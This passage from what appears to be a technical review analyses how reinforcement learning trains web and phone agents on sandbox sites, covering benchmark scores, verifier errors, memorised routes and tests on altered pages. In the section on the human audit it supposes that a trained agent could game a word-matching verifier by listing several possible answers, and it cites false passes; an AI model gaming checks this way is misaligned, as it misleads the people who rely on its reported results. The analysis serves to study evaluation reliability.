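| Llama-3.1-70B, WebRL | 12.7% | 23.0% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WebAgent-R1 | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% |

Imitation added 10 to 16 points, and reinforcement learning added another 14 to 26. The three Llama and Qwen models finished imitation within 3 points of one another despite their very different sizes, so the demonstrations may have limited them more than their abilities did. When Wei and colleagues added long written reasoning to the demonstrations, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher after imitation, at 24.5%. But it reached only 30.3% after reinforcement learning, less than the version without the added reasoning. Wei and colleagues suggest that the copied reasoning patterns left less room for exploration.

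Wei and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B improved from 8.5% to 44.8%. They started their reinforcement learning from a model that Qi and colleagues had released, so their training produced only part of that gain. If the released model was the finished WebRL agent, which scored 42.4%, then training on the 647 tasks added 2.4 points, or four test tasks.

### Sampling error and results by site

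If an agent's true success rate is p, its score on n tasks has a standard error of

$$\operatorname{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a 40% success rate, the binomial standard error is 3.8 percentage points on 165 tasks and 8.5 points on a single site with 33 tasks. The binomial formula treats the tasks as independent draws from all the tasks one could write for these sites, and it leaves out variation between training runs.

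The overall gains from reinforcement learning are too large to be due to chance. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 13.9 points, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, and the smaller Llama model under WebRL gained 21.8 points, more than four times the standard error. Both calculations treat the two scores as independent. WebAgent-R1's four-task lead over WebRL could be due to chance. Even if WebAgent-R1 solved every task that WebRL did and four more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

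The results by site are less certain. Each pair of figures in this table gives the score after imitation, then the score after reinforcement learning. The task counts are inferred from the percentages. For instance, the forum scores are all multiples of 1/19.

| Site | Test tasks | Llama-3.1-8B, WebRL | Qwen2.5-3B, WebAgent-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 30 | 6.7% → 46.7% | 16.7% → 53.3% |
| Content management | 35 | 20.0% → 54.3% | 22.9% → 48.6% |
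| Forum | 19 | 36.8% → 63.2% | 42.1% → 26.3% |
| Shop | 45 | 17.8% → 31.1% | 11.1% → 24.4% |
| Map | 30 or 26 | 33.3% → 36.7% | 26.9% → 26.9% |

The map percentages are consistent with a total of 30 map tasks in Qi and colleagues' results and 26 in Wei and colleagues' own, so the two map scores are not strictly comparable. The task counts for the five columns also add up to less than 165, which suggests a few tasks belong to none of them.

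After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved three fewer tasks on the forum, a drop of about one standard error. The improvements on GitLab and the content-management system are more reliable. Those two sites account for 24 of the 36 additional tasks that the Llama model solved, and for 20 of the Qwen model's net gain of 23. In the other two WebRL runs, they account for about half of the gain. No run gained more than four tasks on the map.

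This pattern could arise because agents learn routes through the sites or because they get better at using menus in general. GitLab and the content-management system keep their settings and reports in fixed places behind menus, while many map tasks depend on searching for a place and reading the result. The Llama model also had much more room to improve on GitLab, where it started at 6.7%, than on the map.

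Wei and colleagues found that their agents took more actions per attempt early in training and fewer later. They interpret the later fall as greater efficiency, which could come from reading pages better or from remembering where things are.

### DynaWeb's simulated pages

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the website during practice with a language model that predicts each page. Given the current page's accessibility tree and the agent's action, this model describes what would change and applies the change to produce the next page. The agent can practise deleting an item or placing an order without affecting a real site. A model's assessment of whether the agent completed the task replaces the verifier's reward.

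The simulator learned from recorded web interactions in the NNetNav dataset. Ding and colleagues mix real expert trajectories with the simulated ones to keep training stable. Their algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation, resembles the group method Wei and colleagues use, but it compares the old and new probabilities of a whole attempt rather than of each token.

One paper reports consistent and significant improvements for open models on all 812 WebArena tasks and on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. Scores on all 812 WebArena tasks are not comparable with scores on the 165 corrected tasks.

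A good WebArena score is also harder to interpret for an agent trained this way. If the recordings used to train the simulator include WebArena's sites, the simulator may have memorised their menus, and the agent may have learned them from it. Otherwise, the improvement comes from practice on other sites. The expert trajectories also need to be checked for WebArena's sites.

### The human audit of WebArena-Lite

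All these scores depend on the verifiers, which still make mistakes after Liu and colleagues' corrections. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.5, without fine-tuning, on all 165 tasks in four settings. Each setting limited the agent to 15 or 25 actions and gave it a structured memory of its actions and findings. Two also provided written guides to relevant procedures on the sites. Human reviewers checked every failed attempt against the state of the site, screenshots and other records.

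| Setting | Passed by the verifier | Successful after review | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 15 actions | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| Memory and guides, 15 actions | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| Memory, 25 actions | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| Memory and guides, 25 actions | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The verifier rejected 468 attempts, 47 of them wrongly. Correcting these errors raised the scores by 5.5 to 8.5 points. Some of these 47 attempts gave a correct answer in an unexpected format, and others made the requested change to the site but ended in a way that the final check did not recognise. In one attempt, the agent found the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport within four steps, but then wrote its final action in an invalid format.

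The reviewers looked only at failures, so the only errors they could find were successful attempts marked as failures. An attempt that passed without completing the task would still have counted as a success. Such false passes matter more for trained agents than for GPT 5.5, because reinforcement learning rewards any behaviour that passes. For example, if a check requires only that certain words appear, an agent could learn to list several possible answers.

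The effect of verifier errors on the published gains depends on whether training changed the error rate. In the audit, the verifier accepted 192 of the 239 real successes, or 80%. If it accepted the same share for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after WebRL's reinforcement learning, the real gain was about 27 points, larger than the measured 22. If reinforcement learning instead taught the model to phrase every correct answer so that the verifier accepted it, the imitation model's real score was about 26% and the real gain was about 17 points. Under either assumption, most of the measured gain is real, as long as false passes are rare. Gan and colleagues did not review any agent trained by reinforcement learning, so nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

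Small differences between agents are much less reliable. By the verifier's count, GPT 5.5 without a guide completed six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 actions. After human review, the difference was one task. An error of that size could create or hide a four-task lead like WebAgent-R1's over WebRL.

### What new tasks on the same sites can show

WebArena-Lite can detect overfitting to particular tasks. When Qi and colleagues removed both the replay of earlier successes and the limit on how far the policy could move in each phase, the agent overfitted to the current phase's tasks and its test score fell below its starting level. The full method more than doubled the starting score. In another comparison, they stopped generating new tasks after the first phase, and the agent improved more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. Training on a wider range of tasks therefore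 helped the agent with other tasks on the same sites.

However, the test cannot measure whether any of this learning would carry over to another site. An agent that has memorised where the reports are can use that knowledge for a new date or product. For example, one test task is to find the top three products in January 2023, using the bestsellers report that clicks on elements 7 and 27 open. One of the instructions generated for WebRL is to find quantities in the same report for October 2022.

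The prompt that Wei and colleagues give their agent reveals even more, because its examples of the action format are three steps towards solving that test task: clicking element 7 to open the reports menu, choosing "Month" in the period box and entering 01/01/2023 as the start date. The agent could have copied its first click from the prompt, without reading the menu or remembering the click from training.

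Qi and colleagues give an example that looks more general. Their agent searched for a pharmacy near Carnegie Mellon University within a 20-minute walk, found nothing useful, and searched again without the walking limit. The agent may have learned a general habit of simplifying failed searches, or it may have learned what this particular search box accepts.

Knowledge of the sites can produce a high score even without changing a model's weights. In *WebATLAS*, Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025) sent agents to explore the sites before the test and stored what each action did, along with details such as the required date format. The exploration used no reward for completing tasks, to avoid leaking information about the test. With this memory and a system for planning ahead, their agent solved 63% of WebArena-Lite without fine-tuning, compared with 53.9% for the best earlier system they cite.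 The score reflects the planning as well as the memory.

The guides in Gan and colleagues' audit are a closer stand-in for memorised routes, because they describe where to go and which fields to fill in. With 25 actions allowed, GPT 5.5 solved 20 tasks only with the guides and 14 only without them. The net gain of six tasks, or 3.6 points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The largest net gain was four tasks, on the content-management system, and there was a net loss of two on the map. On the 20 tasks the model solved only with the guides, its average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9. Knowing a route can therefore shorten an attempt considerably, but some guides led the model to the wrong page. The gains from reinforcement learning were several times larger than the net gain from the guides, though a route practised many times in training may be more reliable than a written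 guide.

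## Recorded behaviour and tests on altered pages

If a trained agent has memorised routes through a site, its trajectories should contain signs of it, such as shorter attempts, jumps straight to an address, or repeated opening of the same menu. Agents that have never trained on the site can do all of these things too, so the signs are weak evidence without a comparison with the model before training.

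### Signs of recall in trajectories

Memorised routes and better reading could both explain why Wei and colleagues' agents took fewer actions late in training. Hwang and colleagues built a system around an untrained model, and two of its features help to separate these explanations. The system summarises the sections of each page so that the model can study only the relevant ones, and it maps each site by exploring it before any task. With both features, an attempt on WebArena-Lite takes 7.20 steps on average. It takes 11.26 steps without the selective reading and 7.34 without the map, so in this system reading a page well saves far more steps than knowing the site.

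Knowing a route can also save an agent many steps, as it did for GPT 5.5 on some tasks in the audit by Gan and colleagues. But shorter attempts are weak evidence of memorised routes, because ordinary competence explains them at least as well. An agent can find a bestsellers entry under a menu called "Reports" at the first try without remembering where it is. Going straight to an entry in a menu whose name gave no hint of it would be stronger evidence of memorisation.

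A direct jump to an address is a stronger sign. If the address appears neither in the instruction nor on any page so far, the agent must have known it or guessed it from a familiar pattern. But the agent may have learned the address or pattern before it was trained on the sandbox. WebArena's instructions refer to sites such as Reddit and GitLab by name, but the browser shows the address of a local copy. Hwang and colleagues noticed that language models often concluded from the local address that they were not on Reddit and tried to go to the real site, which broke the evaluation.

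Hwang and colleagues' remedy was to present the sandbox sites under real names. The software replaces local addresses with realistic ones in everything the model reads, and converts them back in any address the model writes. The model then works as if it were on the real Reddit, GitLab or OpenStreetMap, while the browser stays on the copies. The researchers did not fine-tune their models, so the models' familiarity with the real sites came from earlier training.

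Knowing the address format of a public site probably helps an agent more on some copies than on others. WebArena's code-hosting site runs the real GitLab software, so addresses that follow the public GitLab's pattern should often work there. The forum runs Postmill, so an address in Reddit's format may not work. If a trained agent goes directly to a standard GitLab page by entering its address, its base model may have been able to do the same. Going directly to the page of one particular product in WebArena's shop would be much harder to explain without practice on that shop. Wei and colleagues' agent cannot provide such evidence because its prompt forbids using the address bar.

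Repeated use of one menu is the weakest evidence of overfitting. Wei and colleagues' agent opens the reports menu to find bestselling products because that menu contains the relevant report, and anyone who knew what they were looking for would do the same. The repetition suggests a habit only if the agent still opens the menu when another control would suit the task better.

Two examples in *PlugMem* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a memory module that gives an agent advice based on earlier attempts, show how the best control depends on the task. To find the lowest price of an item, the module advises using the search bar, sorting the results by price and checking the different variants. To buy the highest-rated meat substitute within a budget of 100 to 200, it advises opening the category menu, going to the grocery section, filtering by price and sorting by rating. An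 agent that opened the category menu for both tasks would be following an interface habit. An experimenter could measure such habits by counting how often a policy chooses the less suitable control before and after training. A few printed trajectories are not enough for this, since researchers usually select them as illustrations.

### How much site knowledge is worth

Training can only favour memorised routes if knowing the site helps the agent succeed. Several systems test this by putting the knowledge in the prompt without changing the model's weights. SteP (Sodhi and colleagues, 2024) provides 14 hand-written workflows for WebArena. Yang and colleagues, who built their own three-stage module, criticise such systems because a fixed workflow cannot adapt as a task unfolds.

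1. A language model goes through the records of earlier attempts and extracts facts and procedures. It rates each procedure by how well it achieved its goal.
2. During a new task, the module retrieves the facts and procedures that fit the instruction and the current page.
3. A language model condenses them into advice of about 300 tokens, which the agent reads before it acts.

Yang and colleagues tested this on WebArena with a GPT-4o agent. In a first round, the module collected experience on one task from each template. They then added 23 human demonstrations for the shop and 18 for GitLab, and tested the agent on the remaining tasks with the memory largely frozen.

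| What the agent had in memory | Shop, 149 tasks | GitLab, 143 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Raw records of past experience | 42.3% | 41.3% |
| PlugMem without the demonstrations | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| PlugMem with the demonstrations | 58.4% | 55.2% |

The full module added about 15 points on the shop and 16 on GitLab, both more than 2.5 times the standard error of the difference. Without the demonstrations, the gains were 8.7 and 11.8 points, or about 1.5 and 2 standard errors. Every test task shared a template with a task in the first round. WebArena-Lite's training and test tasks probably overlap in the same way, so these figures give some idea of how much experience with one task can help with another from the same template.

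The raw records contained the actual routes but barely changed the score, possibly because the agent had to read an average of 8,733 tokens of them. The distilled procedures worked much better, but their gain of 15 or 16 points includes some general skill as well as knowledge of WebArena. Yang and colleagues want the procedures to apply in any environment, and the advice to search, sort by price and check the variants would work in many shops.

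Hwang and colleagues' system better separates site knowledge from general skill. It maps each site by clicking through it without attempting any task, so the map holds only site knowledge. It also has general routines for searching, choosing from a dropdown and filling in a form, which are the same for every site. The full system solves 58.8% of WebArena-Lite, compared with 51.2% without the map and 49.1% without the general routines. (The per-site results without the map add up to 86 tasks, or 52.1%, so the paper may have swapped two digits.) The general routines thus helped slightly more than site knowledge, but with 165 tasks, chance could explain that difference and even the whole effect of the map.

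The effect of the map varied by site:

| Site | Tasks | With the map | Without the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 46 | 56.5% | 43.4% |
| GitLab | 32 | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| Content management | 35 | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| Forum | 21 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Map application | 31 | 45.1% | 48.4% |

The map application is mostly a single interface, so there are few navigation paths to know. WebRL's and WebAgent-R1's most reliable gains from reinforcement learning came on GitLab and the content-management system, which only partly overlap with the sites where the map helped most. This comparison is weak evidence because there are so few tasks per site.

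Site knowledge seems to help agents on WebArena, so a policy could benefit from storing it in its weights. But agents' success with site advice in the prompt doesn't show that any trained policy has stored it. To test for that, an experimenter has to change the site and see what the policy does.

### Changing the page but keeping the task

An agent that reads a page should follow a button to its new place, while one that relies on position should click where the button used to be. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested this for single clicks. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, and loaded the saved page for each. The model saw a screenshot and an instruction, and had to give the coordinates of the right element. Each page appeared in four versions:

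- the original
- one with a different visual style and shuffled buttons
- one at 70% zoom
- one with smaller text

Each target also had two instructions, one that named it directly ("Click on 'Submit' button") and one that described its position relative to another element ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

The test compares three models with 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model for text and images. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is that model trained further on interfaces, mainly by imitation and by learning from preferred and rejected answers. GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B after reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation, which rewarded correct clicks. The table shows the share of clicks that landed on the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning.

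| Model | Named target, original | Named target, 70% zoom | Relative position, original | Relative position, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Zooming out lowered scores by 3.3 to 7.9 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. It turned 485 correct clicks into misses and 241 misses into correct clicks. In some of the failures, Wang and colleagues saw models click whatever now occupied the target's position at the original scale. They conclude that the models memorise positions.

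That behaviour is consistent with an interface habit, but Wang and colleagues do not count how many of the misses were of this kind. Zooming out also makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to memory. A button at 70% of its original width and height has 49% of its original area, so an equally imprecise click is more likely to miss.

Shuffling the buttons significantly lowered scores in only 1 of the 12 comparisons, which suggests a smaller role for position. Scores should have dropped clearly if the models had relied heavily on where buttons usually are. The new style and order changed the outcome of 698 of the 4,680 clicks, but 320 of those changes were improvements, so the models were more inconsistent than systematically wrong. Smaller text had no significant effect in any comparison.

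Instructions that described a position lowered accuracy far more than any change to the page did. On the original pages, accuracy fell by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5. Some errors came from matching words without identifying the intended element. For example, when instructed to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the label above it. A web agent with this weakness could do well on a familiar site, where the right label usually leads to the right control, and then fail on a form laid out differently.

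The three models also allow a rough comparison of training methods. UI-TARS-1.5 was better than its ancestor at finding named targets but worse at using relative positions, and GTA1, after reinforcement learning, was the best at both. This fits the results of Chu and colleagues on card games and street navigation. But the models differ in training data as well as method, and GTA1's reinforcement learning used screenshots from five broad collections rather than practice on a few sandbox websites.

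Reinforcement learning also did not remove the sensitivity to zoom. On named targets, GTA1 lost 3.6 points and UI-TARS-1.5 lost 6.2. On relative positions, GTA1 lost more points, 7.9 against 5.4, but it had started higher, so its proportional loss was smaller, about 12% against 15%.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make UI-TARS-1.5 more robust by training it on altered pages. They used supervised fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, here equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters. The training sets had 6,500 or about 25,000 examples and covered different combinations of style, zoom and text size. None improved the model on average. Zooming out had lowered the original model's score by 5.6 points on named targets and 5.4 on relative positions, and it lowered the retrained models' scores by between 5.4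 and 6.0. Increasing the training set from 6,500 to about 25,000 examples worsened performance both on these pages and on a standard test of clicking.

This result weakens the idea that varied pages automatically teach a model to ignore irrelevant changes. But training on 25,000 examples of ordinary screenshots also failed to help, so the problem may be the training method rather than the altered pages. The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning on altered websites would do, particularly if it updated all of the model's weights.

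### Disturbances during whole tasks

An agent can sometimes recover from a misplaced click by noticing it and trying again. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete tasks, using clean and disturbed versions of the same websites and phone apps. They wrote 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks and created 42 kinds of disturbance, such as pop-ups, delays, fake search bars and misleading titles. Each agent had three attempts at a task, each limited to 10 steps, and the task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 judged the attempts, and in a pilot study it agreed with human judges on 94% of verdicts about success.

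All five desktop and web agents did worse on the disturbed sites, losing between 13.8% (OpenManus) and 42.9% (WebVoyager) of their clean scores. WebVoyager, an agent that shares its name with a set of live-web test tasks, fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Self-Operating Computer fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a loss of 16.6% of its clean score.

These three agents all used GPT-5.5, so the differences between them must come from how the software around the model presents the page, which actions it offers and how it handles errors. Any test of what training does to a policy therefore has to keep this software the same. Only the Claude agent used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

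The kind of disturbance mattered too.

| Disturbance | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Visual: changes in how elements look or where they are | 16.0% |
| Behavioural: controls that respond in unexpected ways | 23.1% |
| Logical: misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Temporal: delays and interruptions | 35.3% |

These averages include the two phone agents, which had relative losses of 35.8% and 78.6%. Visual changes, which are the closest to a website redesign, reduced success the least. Delays and interruptions probably reduced it so much partly because of the 10-step limit, since dealing with an interruption leaves fewer steps for the task.

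Wu and colleagues also measured how much the disturbances changed the agents' routes. They counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean route into the disturbed one, then divided by the length of the clean route. When an agent succeeded on both versions of a task, the average was 0.81, or about four edits for a five-step route. Some of this difference is probably normal variation between attempts, which could be measured by comparing two clean attempts.

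A large change of route can be a sign that an agent is adapting. Self-Operating Computer had the highest success rate on disturbed sites and also changed its routes the most, apparently because it kept finding ways around obstacles. AppAgent, one of the phone agents, changed its routes the least and had the lowest success rate. An agent that gives up early can produce a trajectory that resembles the start of a successful one, so similarity to a familiar route is not enough to show that an agent remembers it.

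*GUI-Perturbed* and *RealGUINoise* show that capable models can be sensitive to changes in a page even without reinforcement learning on a few sandboxes. Neither paper tests a model trained that way. A 15% drop in a WebArena agent's score after a redesign would not by itself be evidence of overfitting, because general-purpose agents suffer similar losses.

### A test on an altered sandbox

A more decisive experiment would compare a trained policy with its base model on both the original sandbox and altered copies of it. WebArena is well suited to this because experimenters can modify the software behind its sites.

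Different changes would expose different kinds of memory.

| Change to the site | What would stop working |
|---|---|
| Add a harmless link before the main menu | Memorised element numbers |
| Move the menu to the other side of the screen | Memorised screen positions |
| Put the bestsellers report in another menu | Memorised menu paths |
| Rename "Reports" as "Analytics" | Habits tied to exact words |
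| Give every page a new address | Memorised addresses |

The first change would be an easy test to run on Wei and colleagues' agent. Adding a link could renumber the reports menu from element 7 to element 8. An agent that reads the labels would click 8, and one that has memorised the number would click 7. The experimenter would also need to update the agent's prompt, since one of its examples includes a click on element 7. Moving the menu with a stylesheet would be useless for this agent, because it reads HTML and the order of the elements in the code would stay the same. That move would be a good test for an agent that sees screenshots. Older versions of sites, which *TimeWarp* uses, could add realistic combinations of changes, though they make it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

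Some of WebArena's verifiers check addresses, so they would have to accept the new ones. People should also attempt a sample of the altered tasks. Wu and colleagues did this in their pilot study and confirmed that the tasks were still possible.

The main result would be the share of the training gain that survives the change,

$$K = \frac{S_{\text{alt}}(\theta) - S_{\text{alt}}(\theta_0)}{S_{\text{orig}}(\theta) - S_{\text{orig}}(\theta_0)}.$$

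The share of the gain from reinforcement learning that carries over to altered sites is K = [S_alt(θ) − S_alt(θ₀)] / [S_orig(θ) − S_orig(θ₀)], where S_orig and S_alt are success rates on the original and altered sites, θ is the weights after reinforcement learning and θ₀ is the weights just before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reinforcement learning raises success on the original sites from 20% to 42%. If success on the altered sites rises from 16% to 36%, K is 20/22, or 91%, and nearly all of the gain carries over. If it rises only to 20%, K is 18%, and most of the gain depended on details that the experimenter changed. Using the untrained model as θ₀ would also count habits learned in the imitation stage.

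The test would need more than the usual 165 tasks. With 165 tasks and success rates near 40%, the difference between the two gains would have a standard error of about 7.6 points if the four rates were independent, so the test could miss a loss of 10 points. Using all 812 tasks would reduce the standard error to about 3.4 points. These would include training tasks, which is acceptable because the test is meant to show whether the policy memorised them. Running each task several times would reduce the error further.

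The experimenter should also record what the agent does when an old route fails. It might click the old element number or enter an old address more often than the base model does. An agent that then gives up or repeats the action depends on the memorised route. One that goes back, reads the menu and finishes the task has also memorised the route, but can still search without it.

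## Experiments that narrow the training environment

An experimenter can also alter the environment before training and then test every policy in the original. *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated phone apps that run in a browser, not with websites. The agent sees only screenshots and acts by tapping, typing and swiping, much like a web agent that works from images.

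The apps come from a platform that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe in *MobileGym*. It has 28 of them, including versions of WeChat, a clock and a calendar, and it stores their whole state as structured data, so a program can reset them exactly and check whether a task is done. Wang and colleagues varied three properties of this environment, one at a time:

- reward coverage, meaning how many of the trajectories that reach the goal earn a reward
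- data coverage, meaning how many records the apps hold beyond those the task reads or changes, such as unrelated alarms
- feature coverage, meaning how many functions the apps offer beyond those the task uses, such as a stopwatch

The experiments trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, on 192 task templates. Training had 16 steps of 12 tasks each, so each template came up only once, with eight attempts at the task. That leaves far less room to memorise a route than long practice on the same tasks would. The test used 155 templates, 132 from training with new details and 23 unseen, and ran each three times in the complete environment.

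| Training environment | Successes out of 465 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 180 | 38.71% |
| Complete | 240 | 51.61% |
| Reward for one path only | 191 | 41.08% |
| No unrelated records | 223 | 47.96% |
| At most one unrelated record per list | 220 | 47.31% |
| At most two unrelated records per list | 231 | 49.68% |
| No unneeded features | 261 | 56.13% |
| About half of the unneeded features | 242 | 52.04% |

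If the tests were independent, the difference between two of these rates would have a standard error of about 3.3 points. Only the loss from the one-path reward is clearly larger than that. Wang and colleagues state that they trained and tested under three seeds, and they report a standard deviation of about one point across seeds. But they count 1,536 training attempts for the one-path run, which is exactly one pass (16 × 12 × 8). They may therefore have trained only once per condition, in which case the standard deviation leaves out the variation between training runs.

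### Rewarding one path

For the one-path reward, Wang and colleagues recorded a reference sequence of operations for each training template. They rewarded an attempt only if it reached the goal and its operations matched the reference, even though every other route still worked in the app.

In one group of eight attempts at deleting an alarm, one attempt deleted it by a long press, which was the reference path. Six used the app's edit sheet, and one failed. Wang and colleagues compute the group-relative advantage with a standard deviation that divides by seven, not eight, as in the version of the formula that Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues (2026) give in *Outcome-Mass Alignment*. Under the narrow reward only the long press scores 1, so the mean is 0.125 and

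$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.875^2 + 7\times 0.125^2}{7}} \approx 0.3536, \qquad \frac{1-0.125}{s} \approx 2.475, \qquad \frac{0-0.125}{s} \approx -0.354.$$

When every valid path earns a reward, seven attempts score 1. The mean becomes 0.875 and the standard deviation stays the same, so each success gets 0.125/0.3536, or about 0.354.

| Attempts | Advantage if all valid paths count | Advantage if one path counts |
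|---|---|---|
| 1 deletion by long press | +0.354 | +2.475 |
| 6 deletions through the edit sheet | +0.354 | −0.354 |
| 1 failure | −2.475 | −0.354 |

All seven successful attempts took three actions, so the difference comes only from the accepted path. The narrow reward discourages six correct deletions exactly as much as the failed attempt, and it discourages that attempt much less than the full reward does.

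During the one-path run, 600 attempts reached the goal, but only 333 also matched the reference, so the other 267 earned no reward. On a query about driving costs, six of the eight attempts succeeded by clicking a box before typing in it, a step the reference did not include. All eight attempts received zero reward, so the policy learned nothing from the task.

The resulting policy solved 11 more tests than the base model, while the policy trained with the full reward solved 60 more. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the policy followed the reference routes in the test. The experiment therefore shows that a narrow reward makes training less effective, but not that the policy keeps following the reference routes after training.

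WebArena's verifiers check the result of an attempt rather than the steps taken, but they still reject valid work. In *AgentRewardBench*, by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 attempts on five web benchmarks. The benchmarks' rule-based checks recognised only 55.9% of the successes. For WebArena alone, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) puts the figure at 53.8%. The audit by Gan and colleagues put it much higher, at 80%, but they used a different agent and overturned a verdict only on firm evidence. The *AgentRewardBench* experts also found that about 21% of the WebArena attempts the checks accepted were failures, a type of error the audit could not detect.

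If a verifier accepts a price only with its currency sign, training discourages correct answers that omit the sign. The policy then learns this formatting habit from the verifier, no matter how many websites it trains on.

### Removing unrelated records

Wang and colleagues reduced data coverage by deleting unrelated records from the lists in 78 of the training templates, keeping everything a solution might need. At step 8, halfway through training, agents trained in the three reduced versions scored 45.59%, 46.88% and 48.82%, compared with 43.44% for the agent trained in the complete environment. By the end of training at step 16, all three scored lower than that agent.

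The drop in performance came on templates seen in training, where the three policies solved 180, 182 and 188 of 396 tests, while the policy trained on complete data solved 198. On unseen templates, the three policies solved 43, 38 and 43 of 69 tests, while the policy trained on complete data solved 42.

A plausible explanation is that the policy learns shortcuts when the app contains little data. If a list contains only the alarm that the task mentions, the policy can succeed by tapping the first row without reading it. It may learn this sooner than it would learn to compare ten alarms and scroll for the rest, and then fail when the full list returns. Such a policy has overfitted to the app's contents, even though the app's layout and the kind of task are unchanged.

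However, the evidence for this explanation is thin. The largest loss, 4.3 points, is about 1.3 standard errors, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the templates with shortened lists from the other training templates. Late in training, their policies also developed faults with no obvious connection to reading lists. For example, format errors rose from 12 to 175 between steps 8 and 16 in the version that kept at most one unrelated record.

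WebArena's shop has about 90,000 products, so it is not thin in this sense. Websites and apps generated for particular tasks are more likely to be thin. Wang and colleagues cite one generator, GUI-Genesis, that fills a list of choices with as few as three to five wrong options.

### Removing unneeded features

Removing unneeded features raised success. In the strictest version, an alarm task ran without the world clock, stopwatch or timer, and other tasks in the clock, notes, calendar and WeChat apps lost similar features. Success rose by 4.5 points, but none of the gain came from the tasks with fewer features.

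| Test tasks | Trained with all features | Trained without unneeded features |
|---|---|---|
| Templates that lost features in training (183 tests) | 97 | 96 |
| Training templates left unchanged (213 tests) | 101 | 128 |
| Unseen templates (69 tests) | 42 | 37 |

The gain of 27 successes on unchanged templates is about 2.6 standard errors. These templates belong to other apps, but the policy was trained on them, so the gain is not evidence that it generalises better to new tasks. The loss of five successes on unseen templates is less than one standard error and was measured on only 23 templates. A milder version called MobileGym-Lite restored three functions and limited the size of late updates. It solved 47 of the 69 unseen tests and 258 of all 465 tests.

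In a side experiment that tested transfer between apps more directly, Wang and colleagues trained policies on 72 templates from the pruned group and tested them on the 213 unchanged tasks before training on any of those tasks. The policy trained with all features solved 81 of them, then 95 after further training on the pruned group. The policy trained without the extra features improved from 73 to 89. Practice in some apps thus seems to have helped in others, although better formatting could explain part of the rise. Removing features did not improve this transfer, since the policy trained with all features solved more tasks both times.

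### How the length of an attempt affects training

Removing features may have helped for some reason other than teaching more transferable skills. Wang and colleagues trace the gain to the weight that training gives to long attempts. Their standard method averages over all the responses in a batch, and each response contains one action. An attempt with T_i responses and advantage A_i therefore has a total weight of T_iA_i in the update. An attempt with twelve actions counts four times as much as one with three, whether it succeeded or failed.

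Balancing removes this effect by multiplying each response by

$$w_i = \frac{C}{T_i},$$

where C is the average number of responses per attempt. For two attempts of three and twelve actions, C is 7.5 and the weights are 2.5 and 0.625. Each attempt then has the same total weight of 7.5 before multiplying by its advantage.

To test the effect, the team took the step-12 checkpoint of the policy trained without unneeded features and continued training it in several ways. The last four steps covered 48 templates, 19 of which had features that could be removed. The test used 51 other templates that the policy had already practised and did not see again. The starting policy solved 81 of the 153 tests on those templates.

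| Weighting in the last four steps | All features | Unneeded features removed |
|---|---|---|
| By length | 62 | 80 |
| Equal for every attempt | 80 | 70 |
| Equal only on the 19 templates | 79 | 80 |
| Equal only on the other 29 | 64 | 71 |

With all features and length weighting, the policy lost 24 of its 81 successes, and 21 of those became loops. Equal weighting prevented most of these losses. Removing features led to 18 more successes under length weighting but 10 fewer under equal weighting. Equalising the 19 templates alone closed the gap.

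Wang and colleagues explain that, in the complete apps, some attempts succeed only after a detour through functions the task does not need. Length weighting gives these long successes extra influence, so the policy learns to take detours, even on tasks it could already do. Removing the unneeded functions leaves fewer detours to reinforce.

One of the paper's results fits this account poorly. Equalising only the attempts with positive advantages, which reduces the weight of long successes, raised the score with all features from 62 to just 64. The experiment traces the damage to the length weighting on 19 templates but does not show exactly how the damage arises.

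The size of the original gain is uncertain too. The continuation that removed features and used length weighting appears to repeat the last four steps of the original run from the same saved model. The original run finished with 261 successes out of 465, and the repeat finished with 234. That difference of 27 is larger than the 21 successes gained by removing features. Another branch, with smaller updates from step 8, reached 262, so the original run was not the only one to score that high. Wang and colleagues also report no complete training run with equal weighting, so the evidence for the reversal comes from four training steps of one small model in one simulator.

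### What this means for sandbox websites

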